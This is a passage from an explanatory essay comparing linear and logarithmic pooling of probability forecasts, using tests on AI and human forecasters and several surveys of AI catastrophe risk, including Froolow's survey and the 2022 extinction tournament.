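| Logarithmic, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear, learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Logarithmic, learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the two rules score almost the same. With learned weights, linear pooling scores much better, but some of that advantage may come from correcting bias in the forecasts rather than from averaging them. The learned weights don't have to add up to 1. Weights of 0.4 each turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%, so a learned linear pool can correct models that overestimate the chance of "yes". Two forecasts of 50% have log-odds of zero, so the learned logarithmic pool leaves them at 50% whatever the weights. Adding a constant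 to the pooled log-odds, as the formula for extremizing away from a base rate does, would remove this limitation.

The calibration results fit this explanation. Learned linear pools were at least as well calibrated as the strongest model in 69% of pairs, compared with 26% for learned logarithmic pools and 28% for equal-weight logarithmic pools, so learning the weights did not improve the logarithmic pool's calibration. Linear pooling's lead also shrank in larger pools. With two models, at least one combination matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups under linear pooling and in 8 under logarithmic pooling. With four or five models, the count was 11 under both rules.

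Linear pooling had a clearer advantage in a smaller test. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the web, and 94 of the questions resolved after every model's training data ended. On those questions, the ten cloud-based models had a Brier score of 0.312 under linear pooling and 0.360 under logarithmic pooling. The five smaller models that ran locally scored 0.340 and 0.378.

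All four scores are worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 50%. The linear pool of all 15 models was no better than chance at ranking the events that happened above those that didn't, so almost any confidence was too much, and the more cautious rule was bound to do better. Caution also helped in a formula that Douven recovered from a trained neural network. The formula passes the difference between just two models' probabilities through the logistic function, which keeps every forecast between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, much better than either pool and close to the 0.241 of the best aggregator in the study, a logistic regression with learned weights.

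In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a web-searching agent five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions. Averaging the log-odds of the five forecasts (logarithmic pooling) scored slightly better than averaging their probabilities (linear pooling). Murphy also tried pulling the average log-odds toward zero when the runs disagreed, but making no adjustment scored best in cross-validation. Runs of the same agent differ partly by chance, for example in which pages a search turns up. This is close to the case of random error, in which averaging log-odds lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

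Other small changes to the rule barely change the score. *ForecastBench* reports a test with nine forecasts per question, from three models with three prompts each. The logarithmic pool scored 0.194, while the median and a trimmed mean (a linear average without the most extreme forecasts) both scored 0.197. This difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the margin of error, which was more than 0.02. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, did not test logarithmic pooling but found almost identical scores for the mean (0.1140), trimmed mean (0.1142) and median (0.1138) of ten forecasts.

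The choice of forecasters can matter more than the choice of pooling method. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used linear pooling throughout and changed only the mix of models. It tested every allowed way of drawing five forecasts from five models on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best mix used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

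For linear pooling and the Brier score, an exact formula describes the benefit of such differences. If $L$ is the linear pool and $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

$$(L-Y)^2 = \sum_i w_i\,(p_i-Y)^2 - \sum_i w_i\,(p_i-L)^2$$

The linear pool's score is the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. In the earlier example of 10% and 50% forecasts, the variance is 0.04, which is how much the linear pool improved on picking one of the forecasts at random. As Douven notes, the formula doesn't show that adding forecasters who disagree makes a group more accurate. A new member with wildly inaccurate forecasts raises the variance but also worsens the members' average score.

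### Older tests on human forecasters

Supporters of logarithmic pooling cite *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) more than any other study. In it, more than 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions. The paper derives a likelihood-based formula from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. The formula is an extremized logarithmic pool, and its only adjustable parameter is the extremizing factor, which has to be estimated from questions with known answers.

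According to Jaime Sevilla's summary, the extremized logarithmic pool had the best Brier score. The plain logarithmic pool scored better than the linear pool and the median, but worse than some of the more complex methods. The best extremizing factor was between 1.16 and 3.92. The lower factor turns a pooled forecast of 70% into 73%, and the higher one turns it into 97%. Sevilla later objected that the study had chosen its factor in hindsight, which makes extremizing look better than it would on new questions. The formula has only one parameter, so it is less prone to overfitting than most, which the paper counts among its strengths. The objection doesn't apply to the plain logarithmic pool's lead over the linear pool, because neither has a factor to fit.

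In an earlier experiment, Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two rules performed about equally well. Sevilla points out that the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules' results rarely differ much. In a simulation with ten forecasts per question, Sevilla found that the results typically differ by at most 3 percentage points when most forecasts are between 10% and 90%. When most are between 0.7% and 99.2%, the difference can reach about 18 points.

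Around 2021 people began to use the much larger record of Metaculus, where anyone can forecast. In reply to Sevilla's case for averaging log-odds, Simon M scored forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The table shows the scores with equal weights and with weights that favor the most recent forecasts.

| Pool | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
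| Logarithmic, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear, recent forecasts weighted more | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Linear, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |

Logarithmic pooling scores better than linear pooling in both pairs, improving the Brier score by 0.006 to 0.008. Giving recent forecasts more weight improves it by 0.014 to 0.016, so a linear pool with recency weights beats a logarithmic pool without them. Simon M concluded that weighting people by the quality of their past forecasts helps even more than weighting by recency. Metaculus's own prediction, which uses a proprietary method, had the best scores at the time, though Simon M later noted that it had fallen behind on newer questions.

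Simon M also looked at the 330 most recent questions in a slightly larger version of the same data. The Brier scores were 0.090 for logarithmic pooling and 0.094 for linear pooling, so the gap narrowed from 0.006 to 0.004. The gap in log scores stayed at about 0.02.

Another result in the same data suggests caution about what such tests measure. The geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, scored slightly better than the logarithmic pool (0.114 against 0.116), although its probabilities for "yes" and "no" can sum to less than 1. It scored better because it lowers every forecast of "yes" a little, and Metaculus users were giving "yes" too much probability. When Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" in the questions, the method did much worse, and in a later rerun it no longer beat the logarithmic pool even without the swap. The same bias may have helped the logarithmic pool against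 the linear one, because only about 36% of Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and the logarithmic pool usually gives the lower number when forecasts are mostly below 50%.

### Recalibrating both pools

Alex Mennen argued that averaging log-odds did better in the tests only because the forecasters were underconfident, and expected that advantage to disappear if both pools were optimally extremized. Sevilla tried this on Metaculus questions, testing extremizing factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the best one for each pool. The two pools had identical Brier scores, but the logarithmic pool still had the better log score.

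Sevilla later repeated the comparison on 899 questions, again giving recent forecasts more weight.

| | Plain pool: Brier, log score | Best factor | Extremized pool: Brier, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.116, 0.370 | 1.55 | 0.111, 0.350 |
| Linear | 0.122, 0.392 | 1.60 | 0.112, 0.355 |

The logarithmic pool's lead in the log score falls from 0.022 to 0.005, so about three quarters of it arose because the logarithmic pool was less often too close to 50%. Mennen was mostly right about these data. The remaining lead is small, but it appears mainly in the log score, which is more sensitive to extreme forecasts. A linear pool tends to give such forecasts little influence.

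Sevilla acknowledged that choosing the factors on the same questions used for scoring was overfitting. This probably distorts the comparison between the pools less than it distorts their individual scores, since each pool had one factor to fit.

Sevilla applied Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which is about 1.73 for large groups and does not need to be fitted, to the average log-odds. Extremizing away from 50% gave a Brier score of 0.111 and a log score of 0.351, almost the same as with the best fitted factor. Extremizing away from the base rate of 36% gave 0.106 and 0.340, the best result in the test.

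That last version also used some hindsight, because the base rate came from the same questions. Sevilla found that the rate had mostly stayed between 28% and 37% as questions resolved, so a forecaster could have guessed it fairly well in advance. Knowing the base rate improved the log score by 0.011, about twice the remaining difference between the two extremized pools.

### Extremizing a community that has improved

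Simon M and Sevilla disagreed about whether to extremize Metaculus forecasts in future. Simon M had first tried a factor of 2.5, which slightly improved the recency-weighted logarithmic pool's Brier score but worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386. Eric Neyman suggested a smaller factor. Sevilla tried 1.5 and found that the extremized pool scored best of the methods compared, including on the 330 most recent questions.

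A large extremizing factor can improve one score and worsen the other. For example, a factor of 2.5 turns 90% into 99.6%. If the event happens, the log score improves by 0.10, and if it doesn't, the score worsens by 3.19. The change improves the average log score only if such events happen more than about 96.9% of the time, while the average Brier score improves above 94.8%. Extremizing tends to produce many small gains and a few large losses, so a short run of good results is weak evidence that it works.

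Simon M objected that the gains came from underconfidence that had since gone away. By Metaculus's own measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. Some factor will improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, but applying it to a community that has learned from its mistakes may make new forecasts worse. Simon M also thought that extremizing makes less sense when people can see each other's forecasts, as they can on Metaculus, because their information is then less independent.

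Sevilla replied that a community's calibration probably changes gradually, so its recent record should be a useful guide. Sevilla gave about a 70% chance that a factor fitted to the last 100 questions would help on the next 100. Simon M tested this method on the past data and found that over the last 200 or so questions it performed almost the same as the plain logarithmic pool, and at best slightly better. Simon M offered to bet against Sevilla's prediction at those odds.

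Other evidence supports Simon M's doubts about skilled groups. In their work on information diversity, Satopää and colleagues found that extremizing generally improves averages, but that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none. The more expertise people reported having, the less extremizing their average needed. An extremizing factor learned from one group can therefore be wrong for another, even if both answer the same questions.

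### What carries over to AI catastrophe

The largest improvements in these tests came from weights and corrections learned from resolved questions. Nobody can learn them for AI catastrophe, so the choice is between plain linear and logarithmic pools, and it depends largely on how well calibrated the forecasters are. Logarithmic pooling did better on Metaculus, where the community had long been underconfident, and linear pooling did better with Douven's overconfident models. People who answer surveys about AI risk rarely get the regular scores that Metaculus users learn from, and their forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked in time to correct them. This gives some reason to expect overconfidence, which would favor linear pooling, but it is only a guess.

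A shared base rate also makes the tournament results easier to interpret than estimates of AI risk. On Metaculus the base rate was fairly close to 50%, so moving away from 50% usually meant moving away from the base rate too. For a catastrophe with a very low prior, moving away from the base rate can mean moving toward 50%. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence give probabilities of 3% and 30%. The linear pool is 16.5% and the logarithmic pool is 10.3%. If both forecasters started from 36%, their combined evidence supports 2.3%, which is closer to the logarithmic pool. If both started from 1%, it supports 57%, which is closer to the linear pool. Tests on questions with moderate base rates are therefore weak evidence about which rule suits an event with a low prior, and a low prior combined with independent evidence for catastrophe favors linear pooling.

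The tests also lack the extreme forecasts for which the choice between pools matters most. Seaver's data ran from 5% to 95%, and Simon M's calculation used forecasts from 1% to 99%. Murphy's agent could not submit anything below 2% or above 98%, and Aitchison and colleagues kept their pooled forecasts between 5% and 95%. Peng and colleagues handled forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% the same way under every rule, so a single 0% could force even the linear pool to zero. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the logarithmic pool's veto is a good idea.

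Estimates of AI catastrophe, however, include probabilities such as 0.1% and 0.01%. The Metaculus results favor logarithmic pooling if such forecasts carry as much information as the more extreme Metaculus forecasts seemed to. This would be hard to check even on ordinary questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 847 events a 0.1% chance each, fewer than one would happen on average, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% would take thousands more events. Without such a record, the safer choice is a rule that limits how far one very low estimate can move the pooled probability, such as linear pooling or logarithmic pooling with clipped inputs.

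Like Metaculus users, who can see the community's forecast, people who estimate AI risk often know each other's numbers. This counts against applying a large factor from the 2014 study to a panel on AI risk, though it doesn't settle which pooling rule to use.

None of the results apply to averaging across scenarios, so a good record for logarithmic pooling in a forecasting tournament is no reason to use it for that purpose. Every test pooled people, models or repeated runs forecasting the same event, whereas with scenarios each input is conditional on a different scenario being true. Tammet and colleagues simulated a comparable case, in which a question about "Cambridge" may concern the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Each reading is equally likely, and a claim is 30% likely to be true of one city and 80% likely to be true of the other. Over at least 100,000 simulated rounds,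 the claim was true about 55% of the time, as linear pooling predicts.

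## One set of AI risk estimates, two answers

Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) surveyed 42 people and combined their answers into 5,000 estimates of the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. Pooling those estimates logarithmically gives 1.6%, which Froolow used as the headline figure, while pooling them linearly gives 9.65%.

Froolow wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate of 15%. The fund regarded a move outside the range 7% to 35% as a major change. The linear pool was inside that range and the logarithmic pool was far outside it, so the choice of pool determined whether the result counted as a major change.

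### From 42 people to 5,000 estimates

Froolow adapted a model from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, which breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps. Each step has a probability given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying the six gives the total risk. Carlsmith's figures gave about 5% by 2070. Froolow removed the deadline, told people to assume someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), and added a step to exclude systems that people deliberately order to cause a catastrophe. The table shows the logarithmic pool of the answers to each question.

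| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
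| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The respondents came from three online communities where people often discuss AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. To turn their answers into a spread of total risks, Froolow borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no alien civilisations:

1. For each of the six steps, pick one respondent's answer at random. The six answers will usually come from several different people.
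2. Multiply the six answers to get one estimate of the total risk.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.

More than half of the resulting estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow argued that people who multiply their best guesses miss this lopsided spread. One low answer is enough to make the total small, so the total is large only when every answer is high. For example, six steps at 60% each give a total of 4.7%. If one step drops to 10%, the total falls to 0.8%, but if one rises to 100%, the total is still only 7.8%.

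### Separating the sampling from the pooling

The lopsided spread doesn't lower the linear pool. When the six answers are independent draws, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$E[X_1 X_2 \cdots X_6] = E[X_1]\,E[X_2]\cdots E[X_6]$$

A commenter pointed out that the linear pool therefore needs no simulation. Froolow multiplied the six simple averages and got 9.74%, nearly the same as the simulated 9.65%. Froolow attributed the difference to questions that some people had skipped.

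However, mixing different people's answers has its own effect, because it breaks up each person's pattern of optimism or pessimism. Another commenter suggested measuring this effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then pooling the products. Froolow did so, which gives four possible headline estimates from one survey.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
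| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Switching from linear to logarithmic pooling lowers the result by a factor of 6 to 7.5, while mixing the answers lowers it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. Most of the drop from 17.3% to 1.6% therefore comes from the pooling rule.

Mixing has less effect on the logarithmic pool because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are correlated. If the pool used the geometric mean of probabilities, mixing would make no difference, apart from the effect of skipped questions. The logarithmic pool uses odds, which are much larger than probabilities only when the probability is high. Keeping each person's answers together produces more high probabilities, so the pool is 2.3%, compared with 1.6% when answers are mixed.

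The order of the calculation also matters. Multiplying the six logarithmically pooled answers in the first table gives 18.7%, while multiplying first and then pooling logarithmically gives 2.3% or less. The first figure is higher than the 9.74% from linear pooling at each step because most answers to the individual questions were above 50%, where logarithmic pooling tends to raise the result. Most of the totals are below 50%, where it tends to lower the result.

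Respondents also estimated the total risk directly. The logarithmic pool of these estimates is 23.2%, ten times the result of multiplying each person's answers to the individual steps and pooling the products the same way. So the low headline figure comes from combining logarithmic pooling with a long chain of steps, not from logarithmic pooling alone.

One commenter suspected that the chain itself was misleading. People who are unsure often answer close to 50%, and many don't fully account for the earlier steps having already happened. Anyone who answers 50% to all six questions ends up with a risk of 1.6%. If the survey had listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers would imply a 98.4% risk. The commenter thought that such a survey would be just as misleading in the other direction. Froolow agreed that the choice of model needed its own analysis and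 called this the most important gap in the essay.

### Aida and Bjorn

Froolow thought the strongest objection was that mixing treats a person's six answers as unrelated. The commenter who raised it imagined two equally credible people. Aida gives 10% at each step, which multiplies to one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% at each step, which multiplies to 94%. The linear pool of their totals is 47%, and the logarithmic pool is 0.4%.

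The commenter interpreted the 47% as the view that either Aida or Bjorn is right about the whole subject. The low figure fits a world in which a separate coin flip decides which of them is right about each step. Aida is more optimistic than Bjorn at every step, so their disagreement probably comes from a difference in how they see the world rather than from six unrelated differences. If Bjorn is wrong about the first step, people should trust Bjorn less on the other five.

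The example becomes clearer when the two effects are separated, as in the survey.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Aida's and Bjorn's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Answers mixed at random | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Mixing the answers by separate coin flips reduces the linear pool from 47% to 2.6%, because only one mixture in 64 takes all six answers from Bjorn, and every other mixture has a total below 10%. The 0.4% figure comes from the pooling rule instead. After the discussion, the commenter accepted that the example was mainly an argument against assuming independence, and less one for linear pooling.

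Froolow replied that 0.4% seemed a better summary of what Aida and Bjorn know, because a linear pool treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. Froolow also published the correlations between respondents' answers. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the step about whether alignment is hard, so Froolow thought the independence assumption was reasonable.

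Other figures from the same discussion make this doubtful. Of about 250 answers, 19 were below 10%. Five respondents gave one of these low answers each, two gave two each, two gave three each, and one gave four. If the low answers had been spread at random, about 0.3 people would be expected to give three or more, but three did. This clustering, and the fall from 17.3% to 9.65%, suggest that some respondents were generally optimistic and others generally pessimistic.

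Whether to preserve those patterns depends on what causes them. The commenter who suggested keeping respondents' answers together noted that mixing makes sense if the correlation comes from errors in people's reasoning, such as a gloomy mood affecting every answer. Mixing doesn't make sense if the steps are actually connected. For example, a system that is hard to align may also be hard to stop, in which case a low answer to one question should go with a low answer to the other.

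### Possible worlds or people's opinions

Several commenters thought the headline figure should be the linear pool, whatever one thinks of the sampling. The contest asked for probabilities that could serve as betting odds, and one commenter used the two-stage coin flip described earlier to argue that this requires averaging probabilities. Another pointed out that 7.6% of the 5,000 estimates were above 35%. If these represent possible worlds, they alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

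Froolow replied that the contest let entrants use their own conception of probability, and expressed only a weak preference for the logarithmic pool. Froolow also withdrew a footnote that had defended the logarithmic pool as the source of fair betting odds under some scoring rules. The essay's main claim was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and Froolow thought people should look at the whole distribution instead of any average.

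But that claim treats disagreement between people as if it were uncertainty about the world. Suppose one respondent says 50% because they think survival depends on a coin flip in 2040, and another says 50% because they think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, depending on how hard alignment is. As a commenter observed, the survey records the same number for both, even though they have very different views about which world they live in. Froolow deliberately asked for single numbers, so the answers can't show how likely respondents thought a low-risk world was.

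The argument resumed in 2023 in the comments under Schukraft's announcement of the Open Philanthropy contest winners. One commenter called the logarithmic pool an irrelevant statistic and said the headline should have been 9.7% (the 9.65% figure, rounded). Jaime Sevilla disagreed, and thought the main mistake was treating the steps as independent. Sevilla said Froolow should have worked out each respondent's total and then averaged the log-odds. Sevilla cited the method's record on other complex questions and saw no clear reason to treat AI risk differently, but doubted that surveying these people provided strong evidence.

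By Froolow's figures, the risk is 9.65% if the 5,000 estimates are possible worlds, exactly one of which is real, because the linear pool then applies. If the inputs are people's opinions, there is no need to create 5,000 imaginary respondents, and the real respondents' totals give 2.3% under Sevilla's rule or 17.3% under linear pooling. The headline figure of 1.6% is the hardest of the four to defend because it comes from mixing the answers as if they described worlds and then pooling them as if they were opinions.

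### Outliers in small panels

A few extreme answers had a large effect on the 1.6%. At a commenter's suggestion, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the logarithmic pool rose to about 7%. He had already replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%, but left all others unchanged, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

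Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities of catastrophe by 2070, ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). The table pools these twelve figures and Carlsmith's original 5%, giving all 13 equal weight. It counts "more than 77%" as 77% and one answer of "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%.

| | All 13 estimates | Without the lowest |
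|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Median | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Removing one person changes the logarithmic pool by a factor of 2.5 and the linear pool by less than a tenth. The linear pool has the opposite weakness, since the three highest estimates account for more than 80% of it. The median avoids both problems, but it would still be 3.5% even if everyone above it had said 99%.

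In 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe stops advanced AI first. To limit the effect of outliers, the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and averaged the log-odds of the remaining nine, which gave 25%.

Trimming made little difference. The dropped forecasts were 3% and 91.5%, and putting them back would raise the logarithmic pool only to about 27%. The choice of members mattered more. The pool was 14% among five forecasters who, before joining the group, had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk a high priority. Samotsvety didn't publish the individual forecasts, so nobody else can calculate the linear pool.

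### Zeros in the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament on existential risks reported median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Forecasts within each group differed by many orders of magnitude. Vasco Grilo converted the participants' forecasts into annual risks and calculated several aggregates across all groups. The last column shows the total risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 if each annual risk stayed constant.

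| Aggregate | Annual risk | Total by 2100 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

The linear pool gives a probability about 22 times as high as the logarithmic pool does. Grilo found a similar ratio between the highest and lowest aggregate estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war.

Grilo excluded forecasts of exactly zero from these figures, considering them nonsensical. Seven of the 163 forecasts for AI were zeros, six of them from superforecasters, and any one of them would have made the logarithmic pool zero. But excluding them also removes some of the most sceptical participants, who presumably meant that the risk was extremely small. Replacing each zero with the smallest nonzero forecast, about 1 in 8 trillion a year, lowers the logarithmic pool from 0.0055% to 0.0023%, but the linear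 pool only from 0.120% to 0.115%.

The tournament also gave reason to doubt whether people mean the very small numbers they write down. When members of the public estimated the total risk of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell below 1 in 10 million. The wording can move an answer by about 13 units of log-odds, and a logarithmic pool passes the whole shift on to its result.

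All these estimates are old. Carlsmith's reviewers wrote before the tournament, and the tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate from 5% to about 10%. The figures are still useful for comparing pooling rules, but they shouldn't be taken as what informed people think now.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

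Recent surveys report medians, means or both, and none of those below uses a logarithmic pool as its headline.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) collected probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ran from 5% to 95%, so there were no zeros or tiny probabilities to pull a logarithmic pool down. With the standard deviation of 24 points, the approximation given earlier puts that pool at around 30%. This is rough, because the approximation works best when the answers are close together, but the pooling rule clearly matters less here than it did in the tournament.

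The choice of respondents matters more in this survey. The summit was for people who work on existential risk, and according to the survey itself, they had probably already concluded that the risk is serious. One critic in the comments estimated that the invitees represented only about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's median probabilities, collected in May and June 2026, for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. These medians depend on how fast AI progresses before 2030.

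| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Getting one number from this survey takes two pooling steps. The experts' forecasts within each scenario are opinions, which the institute combines by taking the median. The two scenarios are mutually exclusive, so the reader then has to average across them linearly, weighting each by its probability. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats all other cases as slow progress would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4% by 2100.

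A third recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), uses means. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions about 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds, and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. They gave a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. This is a far lower threshold than the death of 10% of humanity, so most of the difference between 21.5% and the panel's 1% does not come from pooling.

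The pooling rule could still affect this study's main finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If many experts gave low probabilities and a few gave high ones, as in most of the surveys above, fewer risks would reach 10% under a median or logarithmic pool. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results to a wider audience, states that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable and require action. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. They have published their data, so others can check how many risks stay at or above 10% under another rule. The count for a logarithmic pool may depend on whether it covers all five levels of harm that the experts rated or only "catastrophic" and "not catastrophic".

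The most quoted large surveys of AI researchers are slightly older. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the median researcher gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar on most versions of the question, and 10% on one. Kauk's mean of 16.2% comes from the same survey.

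## Which average to use when acting on it

Forecasting scores show how accurate a pool is over many questions, but people usually want a probability of catastrophe to decide what to do. Toby Ord doubted that good scores are enough to choose which pool to act on. Replying to Sevilla's case for averaging log-odds by default, he argued that the right average depends on its use. One of his two examples favours linear pooling, while in the other logarithmic pooling comes closer to the right answer but neither rule gives it.

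### A sure 10 or a chance of 500

In the first example, one option is worth 10 for certain. The other is a gamble worth 500 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 2%. Two experts put $p$ at 10% and 0.1%. Under linear pooling, $p$ is 5.05% and the gamble is worth 25.25 on average. Under logarithmic pooling, $p$ is 1.04% and the gamble is worth 5.2 on average. Ord thought the gamble was the right choice.

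The rules move further apart as the second expert's estimate shrinks.

| Second expert's estimate | Gamble's value, linear pool | Gamble's value, logarithmic pool | Prize needed to beat 10, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.25 | 5.2 | 960 |
| 0.001% | 25.0 | 0.53 | 9,500 |
| 0.0000001% | 25.0 | 0.005 | 950,000 |
| 0% | 25.0 | 0 | No prize is enough |

Under linear pooling, a prize of about 200 is enough to justify the gamble in every row. Ord found the logarithmic results "crazy". If the prize is 500,000 and one of two experts puts the chance of winning at 10%, Ord would take the gamble however low the other expert's probability is.

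Linear pooling fits this decision because the gamble's value is proportional to $p$. It is worth 50 if the first expert is right and 0.5 if the second is, and the average of those is 25.25. A commenter gave the general version. If an option's value is some function $f(p)$, then averaging its value across the experts is the same as using the pooled probability

$$f^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i f(p_i)\Bigr)$$

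When $f$ is a straight line, this is the linear pool. It is the logarithmic pool only if the value rises in proportion to the log-odds, which is rare in practical decisions. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggested a similar rule of thumb, which is to work out which quantity matters, average it on its own scale, and convert back.

Mennen also considers probabilities the right scale for decisions. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%. If the first expert said 3%, the linear pool would roughly triple, and so would the expected loss from a disaster, but the logarithmic pool would rise only about 1.7 times. If the second expert instead said 0.0000001%, the logarithmic pool would fall by a factor of about 300, even though 0.01% and 0.0000001% are both close to zero for most purposes.

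The choice of pool can also affect whether people look into a risk. Another commenter imagined three equally trusted sources who put the chance that some problem closes an organisation within ten years at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The linear pool is 3.4%. The logarithmic pool is about 0.1%, which is lower than the ordinary rate at which organisations close, so by that figure the problem hardly seems worth investigating.

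All these examples average over the experts as if exactly one of them were right, which Ord said was how he usually modelled such cases. Because of that assumption, Sevilla was not fully persuaded, and still preferred the logarithmic pool for experts who had already taken each other's arguments into account. So the gamble alone doesn't refute logarithmic pooling, since someone who thinks 1% is the best estimate after hearing both experts should turn it down.

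That way of avoiding the problem isn't available in real scenarios. The commenter who described the earlier game with two coins, where the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, added a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At the correct 25%, the bet is worth $5 on average. Using the logarithmic pool of 9% gives a value of about −$11, so a player who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

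### Experts who say one in ten trillion

Ord also imagined two surveyors estimating the chance that a rented house collapses on any given night. One says 50% and the other says 1 in 10 trillion. Ord would not sleep in the house, even though the logarithmic pool of the two estimates is only about 1 in 3 million.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that calibrated experts would almost never disagree this much. When they do, he argued, either one of them has decisive information, like someone who has seen how a coin landed, or something has gone badly wrong. If the second surveyor were willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would give the estimate a lot of weight and use the logarithmic pool. For experts picked at random, who might be catastrophically wrong, he accepted that the linear pool could be more robust.

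Ord answered that scientists often do report such numbers. They build a model, its output is $10^{-12}$, and they give that as their probability without allowing for mistakes in the model. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk in that case is 1%. Their overall estimate should then be about 0.01%, not $10^{-12}$. If another expert's estimate is 10%, the linear pool is about 5% with either figure, but the logarithmic pool is 0.33% with the first and 0.00003% with the second. Logarithmic pooling is therefore much more sensitive to whether people have allowed for errors in their models.

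Sempere proposed interviewing the scientists, giving the transcripts to experienced forecasters, and pooling the forecasters' probabilities instead of the scientists'. This would help with AI risk too, but only if the forecasters can judge the arguments.

### The failing institution

In Ord's second example, two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and a decision has value proportional to how long the institution lasts. With a constant annual risk of $p$, the expected lifetime is $1/p$ years.

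| Method | Annual risk | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
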